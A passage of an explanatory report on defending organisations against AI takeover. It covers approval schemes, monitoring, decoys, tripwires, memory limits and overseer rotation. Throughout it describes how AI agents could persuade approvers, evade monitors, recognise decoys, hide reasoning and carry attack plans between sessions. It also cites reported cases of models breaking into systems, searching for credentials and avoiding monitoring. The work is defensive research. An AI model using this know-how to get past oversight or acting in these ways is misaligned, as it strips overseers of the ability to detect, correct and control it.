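The hospital could therefore require a second person to approve any payment to a new account. Suppose the agent would persuade the clerk, who approves first, and the manager, who approves second, 10 per cent of the time each. The chance that both approve a bad payment is the chance that the clerk does, multiplied by the chance that the manager does once the clerk has. If their judgements are independent, that is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent.

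The clerk's and manager's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both people read the same argument. Suppose the clerk is wrongly convinced 10 per cent of the time, and an argument that convinces the clerk also convinces the manager 60 per cent of the time. The chance that both approve is then 0.10 × 0.60, or 6 per cent. The manager prevents only four in ten of the clerk's mistakes, instead of the nine in ten they would prevent if the mistakes were independent.

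Choosing approvers of different ages or political views may do little to reduce the 60 per cent. AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. Those conversations were about political opinions, though, and people may respond differently when asked to approve a payment.

Giving the two approvers different evidence is probably more effective. The clerk could read the agent's request, while the manager sees only the invoice and the new bank details, then calls the supplier on a number the hospital already had. The manager then checks a fact that the agent's argument cannot change. The two should also decide separately, since a manager who sees the clerk's approval may assume the clerk has already checked.

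Two-person approval also has to withstand hacking. If both people approve payments from computers that the agent can break into, it can approve its own request without persuading anyone. Each approver therefore needs a separate device, and the software that counts the approvals should run somewhere the agent can't reach.

Repeated requests weaken the protection further. If the agent can make 20 requests and the outcome of each doesn't affect the others, the chance that at least one gets through is about 18 per cent with independent approvers and about 71 per cent with the linked approvers. The hospital can reduce this risk by limiting how often the agent may ask, and by sending any reworded request back to the people who refused the original, with their reasons attached.

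## Watching what the AI does and setting tripwires

To limit how often its invoice agent requests payments, the hospital needs somebody to count the requests. Permissions always leave an AI free to do some things that could be harmful, so someone has to watch how it uses those permissions. A tripwire is a condition, chosen in advance, that sets off an alarm or a fixed response as soon as it occurs. Monitoring and tripwires can both help against takeover by persuasion or by force, but AI companies' current monitoring is much better at noticing force.

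### What a monitor can see

AI agents are easier to watch than human staff. They leave detailed logs, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that a company can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable with people. The hospital could collect four kinds of record from its invoice agent. Tool calls are the commands it sends to other programs, for example to open a file or prepare a payment. Network traffic shows which addresses its machine contacts and how much data it sends. Messages show what it asks people, or other agents, to do. Its stated reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is the text the model writes while working through a task.

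| Record | Possible sign of force | Possible sign of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Opening a password file, changing a log | Looking up who approves payments and reading their old emails |
| Network traffic | A connection to a forbidden address, a very large upload | Almost none |
| Messages | Asking for a password or a security exception | Repeating a refused request, leaving out the same kind of fact each time |
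| Stated reasoning | A plan to get round a block | A plan to win somebody over |

A separate machine can record network traffic, so an agent that tampers with its own logs can't erase that record. But a manipulative email looks much the same on the network as an honest one. The agent's stated reasoning can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it, which helps against both persuasion-led and hard-power takeover. The model's developer can also inspect activations, the numbers the model computes internally, but a hospital that rents the model usually can't.

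### Before, during or after the action

A check before an action can prevent irreversible harm, but it also delays every harmless action. Monitoring during a task can stop an attack partway through. A review afterwards can only limit the damage and help people understand what happened. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that intervention is meaningful only if people have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before small deviations become serious failures.

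AI companies have often relied on reviewing an AI's work after it finishes. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI check their internal coding agents' work after a session ends. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* describes the system that OpenAI announced in March 2026. A model reads the whole record of a session, including the agent's stated reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end, and passes only suspicious cases to people. A problem in the first minute of a six-hour session could therefore go unnoticed for six and a half hours.

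That system covered about 99.9 per cent of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. The remaining 0.1 per cent may matter more than its size suggests, because it came mostly from custom or local setups, where an agent trying to avoid detection would be more likely to work.

OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small detectors now inspect the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system first detects a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that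 it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The rule is right to make staff stop the agent when they can't decide. It also allows up to an hour between detection and a pause. That is probably soon enough to interrupt an attack like the fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range, which took more than five hours, but far too late to stop a bank transfer or a dishonest email to an official. Such actions need a check beforehand, such as the rule that a person must release every payment the invoice agent prepares.

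### A hundred acceptable messages

A computer can immediately recognise a connection to a forbidden address because it is a single event, but persuasion may consist of a hundred messages, each of which a careful reviewer would approve. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, describes monitoring actions alone as a floor for oversight. It works for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but a slightly one-sided summary of a budget paper is not.

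*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that some warning signs appear only in aggregate. To find them, the finance ministry would have to look at months of its AI adviser's work together. Suppose the two officials who still read the original documents check a random sample of summaries and find 40 that leave out an important fact, and 30 of those omissions help the case for the adviser's recommendation. If the omissions were careless, about half should help the case and half should hurt it, and the chance that 30 or more would help it is about 1 in 900.

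This wouldn't prove manipulation, because an honest adviser that had settled on a recommendation might also come to see the facts against it as less important, as people do. But it would be a good reason to take the adviser off that subject until somebody had investigated, and nobody could have found it by reading one summary at a time.

The ministry could also track how often the minister accepts a recommendation unchanged, and how many decisions each month no longer require an official's signature. A rising acceptance rate may only mean that the advice has improved. It is more worrying if officials are also opening fewer of the original documents, because they are then less able to judge whether the advice is good. These counts partly monitor staff, who should know about them and have a say in their use.

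The method is slow. Collecting forty faulty summaries might take a year, and by then the adviser could have the emergency powers it was seeking. In an informal note on the AISI report, Taylor lists identifying such diffuse patterns as one of the neglected areas of oversight.

### A thousand false alarms

Harmful actions are hard to find when they are rare, even if they are easy to define. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. Each day, staff receive nine alerts about harmful actions and about 1,000 false alarms.

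Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one, so more than 99 per cent of alerts are false even though the monitor seems excellent. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, the company needs about 84 hours of work a day, or 11 people working eight-hour shifts.

One person spending 20 seconds on each alert could review them all in less than six hours, but such a review can become superficial. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes documented military cases in which officers took as little as 20 seconds to approve the output of AI-assisted targeting systems. They mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had reached its result. A reviewer who has dismissed 100 false alerts in a row will probably expect the next one to be false too.

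A higher catch rate hardly helps. If the monitor caught all ten harmful actions, staff would have 1,010 alerts, ten of them real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent helps much more, because staff would have only about 109 alerts, still including nine real ones.

Companies can get a similar result by having a slower, more expensive monitor check whatever the first one flags, as OpenAI does. Suppose the second monitor keeps 90 per cent of the real alerts and only 2 per cent of the false ones. Staff would then receive about 28 alerts, eight of them real, which is few enough for a small team to investigate properly. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

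As with the hospital's two approvers, this works only if the second monitor rarely makes the same mistakes as the first. If it kept 20 per cent of the false alerts, staff would have about 208 to read. The second monitor also can't catch the harmful action the first one missed. A company should therefore have someone read a small random sample of the actions that no monitor flagged.

An attacker that needs many steps is more likely to be caught. If the day's ten harmful actions all belong to one break-in, and the monitor has an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each, the chance that it misses all ten is 1 in 10 billion. The true chance is much higher, because a disguise that works for one step will probably work for the next. Still, a long attack gives the monitor several chances to detect it, and staff need to recognise only one alert in time.

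Monitors don't have the same advantage against persuasion, because no single message has to be harmful. A monitor could flag every attempt to persuade, but an AI adviser's job is to make recommendations. If it sends 1,000 messages a day and 300 contain a recommendation, the monitor will correctly flag all 300, and the reviewer still won't know which of them, if any, are part of a takeover attempt.

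### Decoys

A decoy is a file, password or account that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so almost any use of it is suspicious. In security plans dating from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) describes installing decoys, including fake model weights, for "high precision detection" of unauthorised access, meaning that a high share of alerts are real.

The hospital could put a file called "treasury-admin-key" on a server that the invoice agent has no need to search. The key opens nothing, but any attempt to read or use it alerts the security team. The team has to exempt the backup software from the alert, since it reads every file each night, and keep the list of decoys where no agent can find it. It should also decide beforehand what happens after an alert. For example, the system might automatically cancel the agent's credentials and save its logs, and a person would decide later whether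 to restore access.

Suppose the company with a million daily actions sets up decoys that catch only three of the ten harmful ones, and that lost employees or badly configured programs touch a decoy twice a day. Staff then get five alerts a day, three of them real. The decoys can't replace a general monitor because they miss most of the harmful actions, but they produce so few alerts that staff can take each one seriously.

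Decoys cost little and also catch human thieves, so at many organisations they come close to strictly no-regret. They mainly help against takeover by force. They can also help against a mixed attack if an agent persuades an engineer to look for an administrator's password and the engineer finds a decoy. A hospital could also create a fictitious payments officer with a working email address, to catch an agent that searches the staff list for someone more helpful. Decoys would not catch an AI adviser that talks only to the people it is supposed to talk to.

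A capable AI might also recognise a decoy, or suspect one, and leave it alone. Decoys would still help somewhat, because an AI that has to treat every unexpected password as a possible trap will find real ones harder to use.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

A developer can also set a tripwire on what a model is able to do. In an "if-then commitment", a company names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and promises specific safeguards if a model turns out to have it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company stops developing the ability until they are. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped to develop the idea. Its policy director explains in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) that people who think dangerous abilities are decades away have little reason to object, because if they are right the promise never takes effect.

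This is very close to the argument for no-regret measures, except that the company has to pay for the tests and may have to act when the results are merely unclear.

In August, after announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra might have reached its Critical threshold, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. This finding and the Hugging Face break-in together also led OpenAI to pause one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that type on hold. If Astra was in fact below the threshold, some of that delay was a precaution that turned out not to be needed.

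Painter had warned that such cases would become more common, because it was getting harder to show that a model lacks an ability. METR had built research tasks meant to take a human expert eight hours, and found that models already did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. Developers would soon need to argue that their safeguards were strong enough, since they could no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

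Tests before release can also miss worrying behaviour. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, note that Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company, but that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. They conclude that control should depend less on tests before release and more on live monitoring, gradual deployment and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

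A company can set tripwires on an AI's behaviour as well as its ability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of a coming attack and then watch for them. Verma and Tkeshelashvili applied the paper's list to Mythos Preview and classed the model's searches for login credentials, for instance, as unauthorised acquisition of resources. A company could commit to suspending any agent that makes such a search, whatever its test scores.

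The response to a tripwire also has to hold up under pressure from competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It commits the company to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, being honest about such constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow in practice. That seems right, but the change gives outsiders a weaker tripwire, because Anthropic's response now depends partly on what other companies do.

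### Does any company cover manipulation as firmly?

No leading company's published framework covers manipulation as firmly as biological weapons, and only one comes close to covering it as firmly as cyberattacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons and at least ten covered cyberattacks, but only two, from Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, listed manipulation. METR counted nine policies with capability thresholds, and NVIDIA's was not one of them.

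Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most developed threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company recommends the same level of security against model theft as for its biological and cyber thresholds. But it calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory" because research on manipulation is at an early stage, and warns that the threshold may change substantially. It also argues that very costly security isn't justified, because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

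OpenAI used to have a persuasion threshold. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have reached the top level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion outside the framework, and the company now deals with it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A policy researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators.

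| Framework | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Critical threshold, plus a lower warning level | Critical threshold | Critical threshold, "exploratory" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical thresholds | High and Critical thresholds | None; outside the framework |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Two thresholds | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |

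Anthropic's table has a threshold for misaligned AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. The recommended safety case may include evidence that models don't tend to deceive or manipulate users. This threshold is closer to the persuasion-led route than Google DeepMind's, which covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others. However, Anthropic's threshold is about sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and the policy doesn't set a level of persuasive ability that would trigger it.

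OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion is rarely instantaneous, but that alone is a poor reason to leave it out, because a slow takeover could still be impossible to remedy. By the time the finance ministry noticed that it depended on the AI adviser, it might have nobody left who could do the work.

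A better reason is that the risk is hard to measure. AI already beats skilled human debaters at changing opinions in text conversations, so it would have crossed a threshold set at expert human level, but that wouldn't show how close models are to winning control of an institution. Google DeepMind (2026) has begun to measure how effectively a model manipulates people and how often it tries to, which should help.

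A threshold based on actions might be more useful to an organisation that deploys AI. For example, a hospital could decide that if more than 5 per cent of trained staff approve a forbidden payment at an agent's request during a drill, the agent may no longer contact the people who approve payments. The 5 per cent figure is arbitrary, but the hospital can measure the approval rate and the response is clear. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, which gives the company an opportunity to reconsider its own position.

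### Will oversight get harder?

AISI's May 2026 report draws on the research literature and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. According to the summary in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems. In the informal note, Taylor writes that people can usually catch AIs that deliberately misbehave. But oversight methods depend on features of today's models that developers could lose, and the report identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse. Newer methods aren't yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

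The most important of these features is that models reason in text that people can read. Taylor and colleagues consider this the most informative signal monitors currently have, but one under significant pressure. Some possible designs would let a model reason entirely in its internal numbers, or store its memories in a form nobody can read. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's faulty justifications can also make its misconduct harder for monitors to catch.

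Models are increasingly aware of when they are being tested, which also weakens audits before release. In September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, and that models might be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Developers don't routinely track many of the features that oversight depends on, so they could miss some of the loss of oversight.

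The experts also disagreed about whether developers could prevent harm by monitoring only an AI's actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones. The answer may differ between persuasion-led and hard-power takeover. If the AI's stated reasoning became unreadable, a monitor could still detect a forbidden connection or a stolen password. It would be much less likely to tell an honest recommendation from a manipulative one, since the two can look identical from outside. A decline in oversight would therefore probably weaken the defence against persuasion first.

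Taylor and colleagues recommend using several kinds of monitoring that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and keeping logs detailed enough to reconstruct an incident. They also advise developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and not to train models against the most informative signals. A model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer might even turn down a small gain in ability if it would make a model's reasoning much harder to read. That choice is low-regret at best, because the developer gives up some performance whether or not an attack comes, and a competitor may not do the same.

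## Limiting memory and repeated contact with the same people

Monitoring is harder when an AI can spread a plan over many weeks. A defender might therefore limit how much an agent remembers between sessions and how long it works with the same people. These limits could hinder both persuasion and force, because either may depend on lasting memory or repeated contact.

The finance ministry's AI adviser took two years to earn the minister's trust. In that time it could also have learned which officials avoid conflict, who defers to whom and which arguments had already failed. A technical plan can also take time. An agent might map a network on Monday, find a password on Wednesday and use it on Friday, without doing anything alarming in any one session. It would need to store the map and the password between sessions.

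Developers already design systems that learn which appeals persuade a particular kind of person. *MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasion agent for insurance that keeps a separate memory for each customer persona, including how well logical, emotional and other appeals have worked. In later conversations, the agent gives more weight to appeals it used while the customer was moving towards a decision. An ordinary assistant could store much the same information under the label "communication preferences".

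### Where an agent keeps what it knows

Within a session, a model's memory consists of its instructions, the conversation and the results of its commands. The model loses this text when the session ends. Stored memory is a separate feature that saves facts or summaries and adds them to later sessions. Many agents can also read and write shared files, such as a project's code or a ministry's briefing papers, and can leave notes for other agents, as one did in AISI's July test.

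| Memory | Possible use in persuasion | Possible use in a technical attack | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a session | Someone's mood and objections that day | Passwords found so far | End the session after a set time or task |
| Stored memory | A person's habits, worries and past decisions | A plan, and a list of what has failed | Expiry dates, and one store per project |
| Shared files | Slanted background in briefing papers | Hidden instructions or code | Write access to a few folders, with review of changes |
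| Notes to other agents | Advice on how to approach someone | Account details, a division of work | Fixed message forms and no public posting |

Limiting one kind of memory achieves little if the agent can still use another. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 resumed its attack from only a summary, which suggests that short notes can carry a plan into a new session. The changes an agent has made also last without any memory. Programs it has installed keep running, and accounts it has opened keep working.

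### Choosing the settings

Suppose the hospital gives its invoice agent a memory so that it can learn how each supplier lays out its bills. The hospital could delete every entry after 30 days unless a member of staff renews it. Information has to keep its expiry date when the agent copies it into a new entry, because otherwise the agent could retain it past the deadline without staff renewal.

The ministry could confine its adviser's memory to one project at a time, so that when the adviser drafts pension policy, it can't use what it learned about an official while working on the budget. The ministry could also forbid memory entries about named people, though this would remove some harmless conveniences.

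Staff can check stored memory only if it is in a form they can read. The ministry could keep it in plain text and have someone outside the adviser's regular team read each week's changes. That person would probably spot a stored password, or a note that an official is in debt. A note that the minister decides quickly on Friday afternoons is harder to judge, because the adviser could use it for scheduling or to get a bad proposal approved.

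A limit on session length causes the least disruption when sessions end at natural breaks in the work. The invoice agent's session, for example, could end with each batch of invoices. Starting new sessions may also make warnings more effective, since Anthropic's replays suggest that a warning works best before an agent has committed to a plan. But an agent that writes its own handover could carry that commitment into the next session, so it would be safer for a person or a separate program to write the handover from the logs.

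Less memory can also improve an assistant's answers. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found that the models were more sycophantic with these systems than when given the earlier conversations themselves. Sycophancy here means departing from the correct answer to suit the user. The step that selects what to remember made the sycophancy substantially worse. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that more sophisticated memory systems tended to over-personalise more.

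*PersistBench* (2026) counts an answer as a failure if it should be neutral but is influenced by the user's stored beliefs or traits. A ministry could test for this by asking its AI adviser the same question with memory on and with memory off. More neutral advice would be useful even if no attack ever happened.

### What repeated contact does to people

Most of the long studies concern companionship or everyday chat, so they can show whether people grow attached to an AI but not whether they would give it power.

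*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised study of 981 people, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or in one of two voice styles, on personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65.

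At the end of the month, people who had used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it is hard to tell what effect the month of contact had.

A larger trial by AISI and the University of Oxford found that people can grow more attached to a model while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship.

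Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.92 points a week on a 100-point scale, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Their sense that the model understood them fell by 1.70 points a week. About 23 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a group that had talked to the AI only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

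Other studies found weaker effects or none. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks with the companion chatbot Replika or with word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games proved more habit-forming. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that a review of 12 studies found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no true attachment or addiction.

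*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, although the analysis included an adjustment meant to correct for this.

### Whether the AI's memory matters

Two of the randomised trials turned on the AI's memory for only some participants, and it made less difference than one might expect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people clearly noticed the memory, rating it 83.6 out of 100 when it was on and 33.0 when it was off. Memory made the AI seem slightly more like a friend (by about 3 points), but most of its other effects were too small to detect.

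In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot on five consecutive days about their relationships. Participants felt closer to it each day, came to see it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness grew no faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations than when it didn't.

Deleting an AI's memory does not erase what people remember of it, and those memories may be what builds trust. Memory limits therefore look more useful for keeping an AI from learning people's weak points or continuing a technical plan than for keeping people from trusting it.

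Some evidence suggests that memory helps an AI learn about people. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the number of personal details participants revealed grew faster with the chatbot that remembered. These participants also accepted more of its plausible suggestions in a later task, though no more of its impossible ones. Both results came from exploratory analyses, so they need repeating. Sumida, Saeki and colleagues found in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) that people who felt remembered by a voice agent were more comfortable disclosing things in the next session. They studied only 24 students, and feeling remembered partly reflected how familiar the agent already seemed.

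Akbulut and colleagues also found that after five days, people who had used the chatbot either without personalisation or with memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. This matters for a ministry that relies on second opinions.

A break from AI may have the opposite effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day. The two-week group became less lonely and met more people, and some asked others for help with tasks they would have given to AI. A ministry that occasionally stopped using its AI adviser for two weeks would also find out whether its staff could still do the work without it.

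### Whether persuasion builds up

The eight-week covert experiment by Velez and colleagues is the most direct test of repetition, and its seven weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the persuasive effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their opinions moved no further. Participants were also familiar with the chatbot, having already used it for four weeks, and their average trust in it had risen from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

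Still, fewer than two brief attempts in eight weeks is a weak test of what a persistent adviser could do. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a better resource for studying this. It contains records of 770 Italian adults who each discussed one topic with the same model in four weekly sessions and reported any change of opinion after each session.

The effects of a single conversation usually fade, as both persuasion studies by Hackenburg and colleagues found. In the contest with human experts, 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, compared with 5 per cent of the human persuaders' effect. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that AI dialogue corrected false beliefs better than a textbook at first, but much of that advantage had disappeared two months later. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*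 (2026), however, a dialogue made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large after 14 days.

Because persuasive effects fade, an AI trying to change someone's mind has a reason to raise the subject again. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40 per cent of that is left after a month, roughly the share of GPT-4o's effect that lasted. If the effects added together, the total shift would level off at about 17 points with monthly conversations and about 49 with weekly ones, so limiting how often an AI raises a subject could greatly reduce its influence. Nobody has shown that the effects do add together, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

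### Rotating the people who oversee an agent

Rotation limits how long any one person works with an agent, but it also introduces the agent to more people. Suppose 1 person in 100 is receptive enough for the agent to win over at first contact. If the agent meets 20 people, the chance that it meets at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a wide search for helpers, and rotation would do part of that search for the agent.

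Keeping the same two overseers all year is as risky as rotating them if long contact raises each one's chance of being won over from 1 per cent to 9.6 per cent. Rotation is safer only if the chance rises above 9.6 per cent. The comparison changes if the AI needs both members of a pair to approve something. The table compares ten successive pairs with one permanent pair.

| What the AI needs | Risk with ten pairs | Chance per permanent overseer that gives the same risk |
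|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 18% | 9.6% |
| Both members of a pair, who judge independently | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Both members, where convincing one gives a 60% chance of convincing the other | 5.8% | 9.7% |

Rotation therefore works best alongside two-person approval, provided the two people see different evidence. Where persuading one person is enough, or both read the same argument, rotating among 20 people is worthwhile only if long contact makes people roughly ten times easier to persuade. None of the long studies measured this effect. Growing closeness suggests that the effect exists, but doesn't show how large it is.

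A smaller pool is a reasonable compromise. With six overseers, the chance of meeting at least one receptive person is about 6 per cent. Rotating them is safer than using a permanent pair if continuous contact would raise each person's chance of being receptive above 3 per cent. This assumes that the chance stays at 1 per cent for each of the six, so their turns should be short and the gaps long.

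New people may also notice problems that their predecessors have come to accept. If each person had a 5 per cent chance of spotting a problem, the chance that at least one did would be 64 per cent with 20 people and about 10 per cent with two. But a newcomer doesn't know what is normal, and might miss a slow change that a long-serving overseer would see. Replacing one member of each pair at a time keeps some of that knowledge. If the AI has won over the remaining member, though, that person will train the newcomer, so the newcomer should get a written history from someone outside the pair.

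People who rotate out should lose their authority over the agent on the same day. Otherwise the organisation gradually accumulates many former overseers who can still approve the agent's requests, and the agent needs only one of them to be sympathetic to it.

### Where the limits stop working

None of these limits prevents an AI from persuading someone in a single conversation, because an AI that can make its case in ten minutes doesn't need to remember earlier contact. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, persuasion in a single conversation had far more effect than weeks of covert remarks.

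People may also rebuild an AI's memory for it. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to give the new chatbot a document, written by their usual assistant, describing their preferences. An official could do the same to avoid repeating background information, without thinking of it as a security matter. An agent with access to old emails and minutes could reconstruct much of this information itself.

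Rotating overseers does not stop an attack that involves no overseer, and fast technical attacks may finish before a limit takes effect. The quickest run on AISI's Zero Energy range took just over five hours, so a four-hour limit would have interrupted it but an eight-hour limit would not. Even the shorter limit helps only if somebody cancels the stolen passwords and removes any programs the agent has left running.

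### What the limits cost

The main drawback of limiting memory is the time people spend repeating themselves. If 50 officials each start four sessions a day and spend five minutes giving background in each, the ministry loses nearly 17 hours of work a day. A background file that staff write and approve would recover much of that time. The adviser should be able to read the file but not change it.

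Losing memory does little harm to the invoice agent's work, because it can begin each batch with the hospital's supplier list. It does much more harm to the work of an agent that spends months on software or research, which could repeat failed experiments or undo a fix because it has no record of the fix's purpose. For that agent, a project log with reviewed entries makes more sense than deleting memory after 30 days, although a plan could still be passed on through the log.

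Resets can also upset people. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users of AI companions grieve when an update changes the companion's personality. Staff who feel this way about an AI adviser may look for ways to restore what it lost in a reset.

Rotation requires training time, and a team with only two people who understand the system can't rotate through 20 people. It could still bring in an outside reviewer for a week every few months. The reviewer would meet the agent too briefly for much familiarity to develop, and would add only one person for the agent to try to win over.

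## Protecting and checking the staff who work with the AI

Even if an organisation rotates its overseers often, some staff must still be able to give an AI what it asks for. In security, an "insider" is someone who uses legitimate access in a way that does harm. A persuaded insider does this because an AI has convinced them to, and often acts in good faith. Governments have spent decades guarding against spies, thieves and saboteurs among their own staff, and security specialists are now adapting those methods for AI companies. Methods that limit what any one person can do carry over well, but methods that look for suspicious people mostly don't.

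### How an insider-threat programme works

One of the strictest programmes covers people in the United States who handle nuclear explosives or the most sensitive nuclear material. Its rules are in eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), a part of the federal regulations amended several times since.

Each site starts with a list of sensitive posts. Some involve no contact with a weapon but give access to information about weak points in the protection of nuclear transports. Before nominating a post that the rules don't name, a manager must check whether stricter physical or administrative controls would remove the need to list it, and must introduce those controls if practicable. An AI company could do the same. If no single engineer can copy a model out of the building, the company has fewer engineers to vet.

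Candidates for a listed post need a high-level security clearance and must pass medical and psychological assessments and drug and alcohol tests. Every 12 months they go through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation that includes random drug and alcohol tests, and a review of their security file.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories, proposes matching staff checks to each person's access. A laboratory would give every post one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and people at the top two levels would also be interviewed. The laboratory would screen staff again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

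Between checks, the nuclear programme depends on people noticing things. Participants must report worrying behaviour in their certified colleagues and in themselves. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take that person off sensitive work immediately and tell the programme's management within 24 hours. Managers then investigate. They may reinstate the person, require treatment first, or begin withdrawing the certification. Someone who loses it can ask for a hearing and bring witnesses and a lawyer, according to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*

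Removal from sensitive work does not in itself reduce anyone's pay, and it doesn't count as a finding against them. People who expected to lose their salary for admitting to a drinking problem would probably hide it. The programme is still harsh, because any doubt about a person's eligibility counts against them.

Ordinary organisations can use a lighter version. *Managing Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends intervening early enough to prevent harm, to protect people as well as the organisation. In January 2026 CISA also published advice on building a multidisciplinary team to do this, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*.

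### When the recruiter is an AI

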